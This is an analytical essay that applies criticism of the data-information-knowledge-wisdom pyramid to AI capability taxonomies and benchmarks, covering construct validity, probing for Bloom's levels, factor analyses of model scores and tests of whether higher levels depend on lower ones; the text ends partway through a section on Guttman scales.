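# What the criticism of the knowledge pyramid teaches about designing AI capability taxonomies

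## The knowledge pyramid and the layered scales applied to AI

The knowledge pyramid, often called DIKW, is a model from information science. It ranks data, information, knowledge and wisdom as layers, each supposedly growing out of the one below. Jennifer Rowley, who reviewed the textbooks in 2007, counted it among the field's "taken-for-granted" models. Frické (2019), in *The Knowledge Pyramid*, reviewed the arguments against it and concluded that information scientists would now generally find it unsatisfactory.

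Some rankings of artificial intelligence place whole systems on a scale from simple tools to superintelligence. Others sort test questions from recall to creative work, or tie safety precautions to levels of danger. Few of these schemes derive from the knowledge pyramid, but they are comparable to it because they also put categories in layers and call some layers higher. Designers of AI scales can therefore learn very little from criticism of the pyramid's particular vocabulary, but they may learn a good deal from criticism of its layering, depending on what they mean by layering.

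### Ackoff's hierarchy

Russell Ackoff, a management consultant who had taught at the Wharton School, presented the hierarchy in a 1988 address to the International Society for General Systems Research and published it a year later as "From Data to Wisdom". Earlier writers had linked some of its terms, but Bernstein's *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis* credits Ackoff with first combining them all in one formula.

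Data are at the bottom of the pyramid. Ackoff defined them as "symbols that represent properties of objects, events and their environments". Frické gives the example of an unmanned weather station that records each day's highest and lowest temperatures. These recordings are data, and on Ackoff's account they have no value until somebody puts them into a usable form. Information answers questions, typically ones that begin with who, what, where, when or how many. If somebody asks for the average temperature in July, the answer is information calculated from the daily readings, though the station may never have stored that figure. A single stored reading is also information once it answers a question. Ackoff therefore held that data and information differ in function, not structure, so the same digits can be either.

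Ackoff used "knowledge" to mean know-how. It is closer to the skill of riding a bicycle than to knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, two examples from the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO). Know-how lets a person turn information into instructions and so control a system. Frické's weather example does not include this layer, but it can easily be extended. A farmer who can use the July average to set an irrigation schedule has knowledge in Ackoff's sense.

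Ackoff put understanding above knowledge, and Bernstein explains it as the ability to assess and correct errors. The farmer uses understanding to work out what is wrong with the watering schedule when the crop wilts. Wisdom, at the top, is the ability to see the long-term consequences of an act and weigh them against an ideal. The farmer would use it to consider whether to keep drawing the water at all. Ackoff thought people could never hand this layer over to machines. Frické infers that wisdom does not really belong on top of the structure, because computers can record and manipulate the layers beneath it, whereas wisdom connects those layers to people and what they do.

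Two of Ackoff's remarks did the most to establish the later image of a pyramid. He wrote of his categories that "each of these includes the categories that fall below it". He also estimated that the human mind consists of about forty per cent data, thirty per cent information, twenty per cent knowledge, ten per cent understanding and virtually no wisdom. Frické describes these numbers as seemingly plucked out of thin air. Other people drew the pyramid later from Ackoff's prose, which Bernstein observes lent itself to such a drawing. Most of them left out understanding, reducing the five categories to four.

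### Four claims in one sentence

Ackoff's two remarks are hard to reconcile. If wisdom literally included everything beneath it, it would be the largest category, not the smallest. "Includes" must therefore mean something looser, perhaps that nobody can have wisdom without knowledge, or that people make wisdom out of knowledge. These are two of the four different claims that the designer of a layered taxonomy, one that ranks its categories, may be making.

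The most modest claim is distinctness, which means that the categories differ and a competent person can tell them apart. Ranking adds that some categories count as higher because they are harder, more valuable or more dangerous. Dependence means that nothing can have the higher without the lower, so an AI system cannot have a higher-level ability if it lacks the lower-level ones. Production means that some operation produces the higher from the lower, as arithmetic produces the July average from the daily readings.

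Ackoff claimed that his categories are distinct types, that they form a hierarchy, that each includes those below it, and that information "is inferred from data". None of the last three claims implies the others. A gold medal ranks above a silver one, but an athlete can win gold without winning silver. Driving requires eyesight but is not made from it. A clerk can compute the July average from the readings, but a visitor can look it up in an almanac and have the information without ever having had the data.

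### What AI researchers measure

A capability taxonomy is any scheme that sorts abilities into named categories for description or testing. An AI system's capability is what it can do at its best under stated conditions, while its propensity is what it tends to do. Two models may be equally able to deceive a user, yet one may do so often and the other hardly ever. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as examples of propensities. Its own scheme covers only capabilities, but it stresses that propensities will significantly affect how safe a system is.

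A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation is the whole process of testing a system for some purpose, from choosing tasks and deciding what tools the system may use to running the tests and interpreting the results. It may use several benchmarks or none.

Most scores are meant to measure a construct, an unobserved property such as reasoning or memory. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that property. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a tester wants to measure a system's memory for historical events, but the system can search the internet. A high score then reflects its ability to search, so the tester learns little about its memory and would be wrong to label the result a memory score, even if it was calculated correctly.

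### The AI schemes

Much of the recent discussion goes back to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the single question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis of the grid is performance. Level 0 means no AI. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The comparison group includes only people who have the skill, so English writing is scored only against adults who are literate and fluent in English.

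The other side is generality, which has two values, narrow and general. The 2023 paper placed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the superhuman level among narrow systems. It placed that year's chatbots at "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays competently but were less than competent at most tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to giving generality only two values and proposed five levels instead, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

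The performance levels are levels of degree. They measure a system's standing among skilled adults, and a designer could have set the cut-offs at other percentiles without changing what the scale measures. Levels of kind differ in the type of ability. The best-known example is Bloom's levels, from education, which rank six types of thinking: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Benjamin Bloom and a group of American educators published the original version in 1956, and a revision in 2001 gave the levels these names and moved create to the top. AI researchers use the levels to sort benchmark questions. A question that asks for the boiling point of ethanol goes under remember, and one that asks which of two experiments better supports a hypothesis goes under evaluate. A question's level doesn't determine its difficulty, since recalling an obscure date can be harder than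 judging a bad argument.

Levels with numerical entry conditions can still differ in kind rather than degree. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets such conditions for five levels, from fixed automation through language-model agents and self-improving AI to "Full AGI". Fixed automation must reach an autonomy score of 0.95 on scripted workflows, while the language-model agent one level up needs only 0.5 because its tasks are not scripted. Ranking these two levels by autonomy score alone would therefore reverse their order. To reach the next level, a system must keep improving, relative to the resources it consumes, for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain.

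Other frameworks stack abilities so that each is a prerequisite for the next. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) comes close to this with a five-stage roadmap for robots. A robot at the first stage reliably performs one well-defined task, such as grasping an object. At the second stage it combines tasks, such as grasping and then cutting, so the second stage includes the first by definition. The final stage is an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of daily human needs. The links are less simple between the later stages, which also involve the robot's senses, response speed and ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

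Companies also use levels in their safety policies, where crossing a risk threshold triggers stronger precautions. Morris and colleagues describe the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which was modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. For each AI Safety Level, the policy named dangerous capabilities that a system might have and the containment or deployment measures that the company should then take. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) separates such frameworks from definitions that only describe or measure, because the frameworks settle by fiat whether a company may deploy a system. A misplaced boundary misleads readers of a descriptive scale, but in a safety policy it can leave a dangerous system without safeguards.

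The scheme of Burnell and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, is the least like a pyramid of the group. Eight of its ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that combine several of the eight. Testers compare the system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They report the scores separately, as a capability profile, without merging them into one level. Shane Legg, Allan Dafoe and Meredith Ringel Morris co-authored both this scheme and the 2023 grid.

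### Ancestors and borrowers

Most designers of these schemes say what they modelled them on, and none of them names the pyramid. Morris and colleagues point to the standard levels of driving automation, as does the robot roadmap. Anthropic drew on biosafety, and Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology and neuroscience. Kardashev, an astronomer, ranked civilisations by the energy they command. The first version of Bloom's taxonomy is more than thirty years older than Ackoff's article.

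Two recent works borrow directly from the pyramid. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews language models built for research, cites Ackoff and Rowley and sets out five tiers of scientific knowledge: factual, theoretical, methodological and technological, modelling and simulation, and insight. Each tier requires something different of AI, from parsing raw measurements at the bottom to connecting distant fields at the top. However, the survey's examples from the history of science move both up and down the tiers. Kepler worked upwards from Tycho Brahe's observations to the laws of planetary motion, while Einstein's 1916 prediction of gravitational waves worked downwards, guiding the construction of the detectors that found them in 2015. The survey is also inconsistent about the order of the tiers. It lists methods third, above theory, but describes them as an intermediate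 layer between facts and theories.

Eduardo's *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) reuses Ackoff's title and five categories but drops the layers. It treats data, information, knowledge, understanding and wisdom as functions, respectively: observing, interpreting in context, modelling and predicting, criticising the model, and judging what to do. An inquiry may begin with any of them and return to it repeatedly. Eduardo restores understanding because the four-layer version has no place for checking whether a model should be trusted.

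In one of the paper's examples, a health insurer's model supplies knowledge by forecasting what patients will cost. Asking whether cost is a fair stand-in for medical need belongs to understanding. Eduardo cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues in which using cost this way produced substantial racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' care. The algorithm predicted cost well, but cost was not a valid measure of need. Deciding who should receive extra care requires wisdom, which Eduardo looks for in the policy and its oversight rather than in the software.

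### Which scheme asserts what

| Scheme | Distinct | Ranked | Higher needs lower | Higher comes from lower | Type of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackoff's hierarchy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kind |
| Performance levels of Morris and colleagues | By cut-off | Yes | By arithmetic | No | Degree |
| Bloom's levels | Yes | Yes | Yes in 1956, weaker in 2001 | No | Kind |
| Anthropic's 2023 safety levels | Yes | Yes, by risk | No | No | Mostly kind |
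| Ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Yes, with overlap | No | For the two composites | No | No levels |
| Five tiers in *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the reverse | Kind |
| Five functions of Eduardo | Yes | No | Each relies on others | No | No levels |

The entry "by arithmetic" marks the main practical difference between degree and kind. A system that beats 90 per cent of skilled adults at a task has also beaten 50 per cent of them. The dependence claim is true of any scale of degree because of how numbers work, so no experiment could overturn it. For levels of kind, researchers have to test the claim. For example, they have to find out whether a system that evaluates arguments well must also remember the relevant facts, and the answer may differ between people and machines.

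Morris and colleagues do make dependence claims of that riskier sort, but not about their performance levels. They call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, "key prerequisites" for generality. They also add a separate scale of autonomy, on which AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent, and suggest that the last three roles may work well only if the system is strong in metacognition. These levels differ in kind, and greater capability "unlocks" them without obliging anyone to use them. Claims about what they depend on need evidence, whereas a system at a higher performance level meets the lower ones by definition.

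Burnell and colleagues show that one faculty can depend on others without being ranked above them. Problem solving draws on reasoning and memory, but it has one line in their profile, like any other faculty. Anthropic's safety levels are the opposite case, since a company can rank dangers by the precautions they require without assuming that greater dangers develop from lesser ones.

Most AI schemes have dropped the claim that each level is produced from the one below. In the table, only Ackoff and the survey that cites him make this claim, and the survey adds that higher levels also feed into lower ones. Objections to the idea that knowledge is refined data therefore do not apply to most AI taxonomies. Objections to the distinctness of the categories apply to every row, and objections to their order apply to every scheme that ranks them.

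## How names for levels come to be treated as real things

Reification means treating a category that somebody made for convenience as a thing that exists independently of the scheme it belongs to. Named categories make this easy to do, and it usually happens in four steps, none of which looks like a mistake at the time. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well its language model reasons. It names one category of ability "reasoning" and writes two hundred puzzles to test it. The model solves 160, and the laboratory reports a reasoning score of 80 per cent. A few months later somebody asks why the model did so well on the puzzles, and a colleague answers that it has strong reasoning ability.

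That answer explains nothing, because the only evidence for the ability is the score it is supposed to explain. The laboratory would need separate evidence that the ability exists. It might find, for instance, that models with high puzzle scores also judge unfamiliar legal arguments better than models that simply know more facts.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results "as if they are synonymous with model capabilities". Kearns illustrates the evidence needed to support this with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If all benchmarks correlate equally strongly with one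 another, the scores are evidence of something general that helps with benchmarks, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

Even turning answers into a score involves a choice. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference that already assumes some theory of what capability is. Most evaluators average the answers, which treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead sets the probability of a correct answer at σ(aθ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Two models that each answer half the questions correctly have the same average, but they can get different values of θ if their mistakes fall on questions with different values of a. Both results might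 appear under the heading "reasoning", and a reader who saw only the heading would not know which method produced the result.

### Three words and 130 definitions

People came to treat the pyramid's names as names for things, even though the names seldom had test scores attached. Between 2003 and 2005, Zins (2007) consulted an international panel of 57 leading information scientists from 16 countries about the foundations of their field. Forty-five of them supplied 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge. The count alone is little evidence of disagreement, since 45 people who each define three words will write 135 definitions even if they agree perfectly.

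Scholars disagree about the content of the levels, and Zins set out their views one by one in *Knowledge Map of Information Science*. Shifra Baruchson-Arbib defines data as sensory stimuli, Donald Hawkins as facts and statistics that people can count and store, and Glynn Harmon as waves or particles of energy that an organism selects. Quentin Burrell describes data as items of "numeric or other information" and adds that without context they are "devoid of information". H.M. Gladney holds that nobody can communicate knowledge in speech or writing. Michael Buckland accepts a looser usage in which knowledge includes anything recorded that somebody could recover, even if no living person knows it.

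The panel also disagreed about the layering. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic borrows a textile analogy in which people spin fleece (data) into yarn (information) and weave the yarn into cloth (knowledge). Harmon reverses the first step by defining information as the frame of mind that guides the selection of data. Rafael Capurro rejects the whole sequence as "a fairytale".

Rowley (2007), in *The wisdom hierarchy*, compared widely read textbooks and found conflicting definitions. Baškarada and Koronios (2013), in *Data, Information, Knowledge, Wisdom (DIKW)*, reproduce some of them. Several textbooks define data as having no meaning, while others define them as recorded descriptions of events and transactions, which must mean something to count as descriptions. One defines knowledge as made from "data and/or information", so it can come directly from data, without the information layer. Wisdom is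 accumulated knowledge in one book, foresight in another and ethical judgement in a third.

The textbooks do share a habit of defining each term by the one below it, which is enough to produce a hierarchy on paper whether or not its levels exist in the world. Baškarada and Koronios recognise the confusion but think it unfeasible to abandon the hierarchy, because most of the literature on information systems relies on it. This practical reason would apply equally to a hierarchy that corresponded to nothing.

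A category can be real even when its definition is disputed. Biologists have long argued over the definition of a species without doubting that cats differ from dogs. But biologists can examine the animals, and it is much less clear what a scholar could examine to settle whether a given set of figures is data or information. *The Difference between DIKW Hierarchy and Data-Centricity*, from the data managers' association DAMA Finland, illustrates the difficulty with a made-up table of Covid tests over thirty days. In the table, Lagos has 20 million people, 773 tests and 195 positive results, while Wellington has 400,000 people, 55,211 tests and 1,900 positive results.

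The World Health Organization uses the table as raw data for its international statistics. The hospitals regard it as information, because they compiled it from their own records for that purpose. A traveller can use it as knowledge to conclude that Wellington is safer than Lagos. Wellington has more positive results, but only about 3 per cent of its tests are positive, against 25 per cent in Lagos. Since all three use the same figures, DAMA Finland infers that "data", "information" and "knowledge" describe perspectives on one object and that a single word would do.

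The example shows that a table doesn't belong to a level in itself. The levels can still be meaningful, because the traveller brings an understanding of what a low number of tests implies, which isn't in the table. Baškarada and Koronios make this point with a blood test, from which a doctor can learn more than the patient can. They keep the distinction between data and information but locate information in the reader's mind.

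Ackoff had already said that data and information differ in function, yet he also claimed that forty per cent of the mind is data and thirty per cent information. It is hard to see what could count as evidence for these figures, because they turn a distinction between uses into a division of contents. If a remembered temperature is data until somebody asks about it and information afterwards, it has no fixed place in either share.

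### Jennex's defence

Jennex (2009) defends the pyramid but gives up any claim that it describes nature. In *Re-Visiting the Knowledge Pyramid*, Jennex agrees that the usual version "is too basic and fails to represent reality". In a passage that Frické quotes, Jennex calls the pyramid an artefact of knowledge management (collecting and sharing what an organisation knows) and "not an artifact of reality". On this view, managers look for the knowledge their organisation needs for particular tasks, rather than trying to capture all knowledge or wisdom. A pyramid can then describe what a company keeps at each stage of filtering, without implying that minds or the world have the same shape.

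This defence protects the pyramid from most of the evidence above, since a company can fix its own definitions and ignore Zins's panel. But it limits what anyone can infer from the pyramid. A company's filing scheme is no reason to believe that people have less wisdom than knowledge or that machines will master the layers in order. The defence also requires the scheme to be good for the company, which Frické disputes. He argues that the pyramid encourages organisations to collect data blindly in the hope that it will become information, when they would do better to start with a question and look for data that would answer it.

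### Thousands of names for abilities

AI researchers have produced far more terms than the three for which Zins found many meanings. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *RepBench*, collected 13,427 papers about benchmarks and extracted what each was meant to measure. They found 14,896 mentions of such targets and, after merging duplicates, 9,576 distinct concepts, or roughly two for every three mentions. Some of this variety is only phrasing, and a looser rule for merging would have left fewer concepts. Li and colleagues also sorted the concepts into 182 categories and 13 families. But a reader can't tell from two of the original names alone whether they refer to two abilities or one.

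Li and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks that share a target have anything else in common. They ran benchmark questions through 12 language models and recorded the activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each of 94 targets, they averaged the activations from half the relevant benchmarks and tried to match that average to the one from the other half. They succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. When they compared only the words and word pairs in the questions, without a language model, they succeeded 10 per cent of the time. Benchmarks with the same label do resemble one another, but much of the resemblance may come from shared vocabulary.

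### Bloom's levels inside language models

Vocabulary is also the main difficulty with the most direct attempt to find a layered taxonomy inside AI systems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) looked for Bloom's six levels in four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,128 educational questions already labelled by Bloom level, 188 per level. They fed each question to a model and recorded the activations at the last token, before the model began to answer. Then they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the level from those activations, and tested it on questions it had not seen.

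The probes reached about 90 per cent accuracy, against 16.7 per cent for guessing. They reached it early, at the second of 36 layers in Qwen and the eleventh of 34 in Gemma. Most errors were between neighbouring levels, such as analyse and evaluate. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take this as evidence that the models organise questions in a way that preserves the order of Bloom's taxonomy.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli's own controls suggest more caution. Questions at each level tend to use typical verbs, such as "define" for remember and "justify" for evaluate. A classifier that saw only which words a question contained, weighted by distinctiveness, reached 73 per cent. Another that used sentence embeddings, numerical summaries of each question's meaning, reached 62 per cent. Wording therefore accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. The remaining 17 points could reflect something deeper,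 and the more scattered errors of the text-only classifiers support that reading. But those classifiers are crude, and a language model also registers word order, grammar and style, any of which could reveal the level. The one regular confusion between distant levels was between apply and create, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute to the commands that both kinds of question often contain.

The source of a question could also reveal its level. Some questions came from students on computer science courses and others from a collection of multiple-choice items. Raimondi and Gabbrielli balanced the number of questions per level, but they report no control for source. If most of the create questions came from one source and most of the remember questions from the other, a probe could score well by detecting the source rather than the level. Training the probe on one source and testing it on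 the other would help to rule this out.

A probe can learn almost any label that correlates with something in the text. Researchers could probably train one to tell questions by British authors from questions by American ones, and nobody would conclude that the model has a British and an American level of thinking. The probe also classifies the question before the model answers it, so a model may encode that a question calls for evaluation and still evaluate badly.

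Raimondi and Gabbrielli tried to go further by steering one of the models, which means altering its activations while it runs. When they pushed the activations towards those typical of create questions, the probe's prediction rose by about 1 to 1.5 levels. This mainly confirms that they had moved the activations in the direction the probe measures. The model's text sometimes became more analytical after a moderate push at an early layer, but stronger pushes, or pushes at later layers, often made it repeat words. Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that the shift in the probe's prediction is not enough to show that the model reasons at a higher level.

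Li and colleagues used an algorithm to group the 94 targets by the similarity of their activations, without giving it any labels, and compared the result with their 13 families. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the 12 models scored between 0.05 and 0.13. Coding, mathematics and multilingual tasks often formed their own groups, but reasoning, factual accuracy, social skills and safety were mixed together. Categories that look separate in the benchmark literature thus corresponded only weakly to how these models represent the questions.

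### Groupings in the scores of many models

Researchers can also look for real divisions without activations, by studying which models do well at which tasks. If abilities are separate, some models should be strong in one and weak in another. Researchers usually look for this pattern using factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. It assumes that x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores, f is its standing on a few unobserved factors, L is how strongly each task depends on each factor, and e is error. The method finds the factors from the correlations between tasks, and the researcher then names them.

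Kearns reviews the two pioneering studies. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, but the statistical fit was poor, partly because they had only 29 models. Burnell later led the ten-faculty scheme at Google DeepMind. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to fit categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human abilities that separates fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and other abilities. They settled on one general factor, which accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores, and one smaller factor that mixed literacy with subject knowledge.

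Later studies have used more models or a wider range of tasks, without converging on a set of abilities:

| Study | Models | Tasks | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 34 | Language modelling, reasoning, comprehension |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard | One general, one mixed |
| Maimon and colleagues (2025) | 60 | 44 | Eight |
| Haznitrama and colleagues (2026) | 156 | 10 | One general |
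| Kearns (2026) | 4,395 | 19 | One dominant, or three main ones after rescaling |

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list of factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They named the factors afterwards, with help from two language models, based on the tasks most closely tied to each. The names include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. The factors often group benchmarks differently from the usual labels. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA both test factual question answering but belong to different factors. An arithmetic benchmark shares a factor with a test of faithful summaries, apparently because both require exactness.

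Maimon and colleagues do not present their eight skills as the only correct set, and the mathematics could not show that they are. Rotating the factors and adjusting L to match leaves the product Lf unchanged, so the rotated factors fit the scores equally well, just as tilting the grid on a map does not move any town. Researchers choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret and a rule for how many factors to keep.

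Kearns's results show how much can depend on such choices. An ordinary analysis of 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variation. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that the general ability that Ilić and Gignac describe is a stand-in for size. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size as a separate variable, three factors replace the dominant one, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

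But that analysis also converts the scores to a logit scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom. A gain from 90 to 99 per cent then counts more than six times as much as a gain from 50 to 59. Kearns reports that the logit scale without the size variable gives almost the same three shares: 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the change of scale, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the general factor. Whether researchers find one main ability or three in these models depends on which scale they choose beforehand.

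None of the five studies recovered a published taxonomy, but only Ilić and Gignac tried to fit one, so the others are not failed tests of Bloom's levels or of DeepMind's ten faculties. Factor analysis also describes how models differ from each other, not how any one model works. If developers always improve coding and mathematics together, the two will look like a single ability, even if a model could have one without the other.

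Research using human tests gives another reason to be cautious about borrowed names. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then adapted three psychological tests for language models, including one of spatial working memory. In that test, participants open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes they know are empty. People have to remember their moves, but the models received a full record of theirs. Eleven people scored 0.90 on average without a record and 0.98 with one. Some models scored close to zero on the harder picture version despite having the record, and GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures.

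Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the adapted test still measures the part of working memory that updates and uses information. That is reasonable, but the name "working memory" now covers two different weaknesses. The people mostly lost points by forgetting, while the models lost them by misreading the pictures or mishandling a record that was available to them. A developer who saw only a low score for "working memory" might try to improve the model's memory without fixing either of the model's problems.

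### Useful categories that are not natural ones

An evaluator can reply that categories can be useful without being natural divisions. Postal districts exist only because a postal service drew them, yet they help get letters delivered. Jennex defends the pyramid on similar grounds, and Jo and Wilson hold that no theory of capability is strictly better than the rest, provided that evaluators state which one they have adopted. The eight skills of Maimon and colleagues can be useful in the same way. Two models with almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had clearly different skill profiles. A law firm that needs a model for long documents could use that difference to choose between them, whether or not "long-document comprehension" exists as a separate faculty.

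The reply is sound, but it only lightens the burden of proof. Results from tests that share a name still have to agree with one another more than with results from tests of other things. The category should also add information beyond simpler descriptions, such as the model's size, its average score or the wording of the questions. A result that disappears when researchers rescale the scores is a poor basis for a decision. Different people also need to sort the same questions in the same way, and the scores should help predict performance on new tasks. An evaluator who makes only this weaker claim can't say that a model succeeded because it has the ability.

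The evidence a scheme needs therefore depends on what people use it to claim. A laboratory may use Bloom's levels only to check that its test isn't all recall questions, which requires just a consistent way of sorting the questions. If it announces that its model has reached the "evaluate" level, it needs to show that scores on different tests of evaluation correlate more closely with one another than with scores on tests of recall, and that this holds among models of similar size.

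## Whether a higher level depends on the ones below it

People who hear that a model has reached the "evaluate" level are likely to assume that it can also do everything on the levels below. If higher levels do depend on lower ones, developers can skip a lot of testing, because a model that passes at the top can be assumed to pass at every level below. Otherwise, a model that judges arguments well may still get basic facts wrong, and its developer may never have checked whether it does.

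Critics of the knowledge pyramid have long attacked its order, but they mostly attack the stronger claim that each layer is derived from the one below. Their arguments need sorting before anyone applies them to AI.

### Frické's case against building upwards

Ackoff held that people infer information from data. Frické answers with the statement "all rattlesnakes are dangerous", which is information a hiker could use. The data behind it are statements about individual snakes, such as "this rattlesnake is dangerous". No number of these entails the general statement, because the next rattlesnake may be harmless. Frické adds that ordinary databases store only concrete facts of this kind, joined by "and". A database could therefore list a million dangerous rattlesnakes without containing the general statement.

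A defender of the pyramid could point out that people often accept general statements on good evidence, without a deductive proof. But the step upwards then requires something besides the data, such as a judgement that the snakes on the list are typical of the rest. In an earlier critique, from 2009, Frické traced the pyramid to inductivism, the view that general knowledge accumulates from observations, and operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. He considers both philosophical positions dated.

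Some information is about things that nobody can observe directly. Physicists calculate the mass of an electron, about 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, from other measurements with the help of a theory. Even a simple reading needs some theory. An observer who sees a voltmeter's needle pointing to 2 has to know how the meter works before recording 2 volts.

Frické finds the next step, from information to know-how, no easier to explain. A child may not need any particular piece of information to learn to ride a bicycle. Advice to put weight on the outside pedal when cornering can improve the skill of someone who already rides, but that information is not a component of the skill.

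Frické accepts that wisdom depends on data, information and know-how. But he denies that these lower layers produce wisdom, because it also needs more and so is "not a distillation" of them. Someone who has memorised every fact about the countries of the world, for example, is not wise just because of that.

### Tuomi's reversal

On the usual account, data are a prerequisite for information, and information is a prerequisite for knowledge. Tuomi (1999), in *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, argues the reverse, that data emerge only after people have information, and information only after they have knowledge. The weather station from Frické's example shows how knowledge could come first. Before the station can record anything, somebody has to know that temperature affects things worth predicting, choose a scale, and decide that the daily high and low are worth keeping.

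The claims that knowledge depends on data and that data depends on knowledge conflict only if both refer to the same knowledge. Someone must know about thermometers before taking the July readings, but learns about the July climate from them. So the question of whether knowledge depends on data can be answered only for specific knowledge and specific data. The same is true of reasoning and memory in AI. To reason about the premises in a user's message, a model may need to remember those premises but not the date of the Lisbon earthquake.

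### From statements to abilities

The rattlesnake argument is about logical inference, which holds only between statements. A model's skill at judging arguments and its recall of facts are abilities, not statements, so the gap between "some" and "all" doesn't show whether a model can have the skill without the recall. The electron argument doesn't show this either. Both arguments count only against the claim that higher levels come from lower ones, which most AI schemes have dropped.

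Experiments can test the remaining objections. The bicycle example suggests looking for systems that can use a rule but can't state it. Frické's point about wisdom suggests testing whether a system that passes all the lower levels also passes the higher one. Tuomi's reversal suggests that a lower-level ability may sometimes depend on a higher-level one. For instance, a reader may have to understand a sentence before making out the letters of a smudged word in it.

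### Why falling averages are not enough

If each level depends on the ones below it, no system passes a higher level while failing a lower one, though a system may pass the lower and fail the higher. To test this claim, an evaluator needs to state it exactly. Let Lᵢ(s) be 1 if system s passes level i and 0 if it fails. The claim is that, for every system s and every pair of levels i < j, if Lⱼ(s) = 1 then Lᵢ(s) = 1.

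A drop in average scores from each level to the next, which evaluators often offer as evidence instead, is not enough to show that a higher level depends on the ones below it. In an invented example, two groups of eight systems take tests at three levels. A result of 110 means that a system passed levels 1 and 2 and failed level 3.

| Result | Systems in group A | Systems in group B |
|---|---|---|
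| 111 | 1 | 3 |
| 110 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pass rate, level 1** | 75% | 75% |
| **Pass rate, level 2** | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| **Pass rate, level 3** | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Both groups have the same pass rates, which fall steadily from level to level. In group B, every system that passes level 3 also passes the levels below. In group A, two of the three systems that pass level 3 fail level 1. A chart of the averages would look the same for both groups, so an evaluator who wants to defend the claim that higher levels depend on lower ones has to publish each system's results.

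Pass rates can refute the claim, however. If more systems pass level 2 than level 1, at least one of them must have passed level 2 while failing level 1.

Such a table also provides less evidence than one might expect from the number of systems in it. A system is evidence about whether the higher level depends on the lower one only if it fails the lower level or passes the higher one, and it is a counterexample only if it does both. If every current model passes a recall test, none can be a counterexample, and the results give no reason to think that recall is necessary for anything.

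### Guttman's scale

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman devised a way to measure how closely a set of answers follows a cumulative order. On a perfect Guttman scale, you can tell which items a person passed from their total score. With three levels, a person who scores 2 must have passed the two lowest levels and failed the highest.

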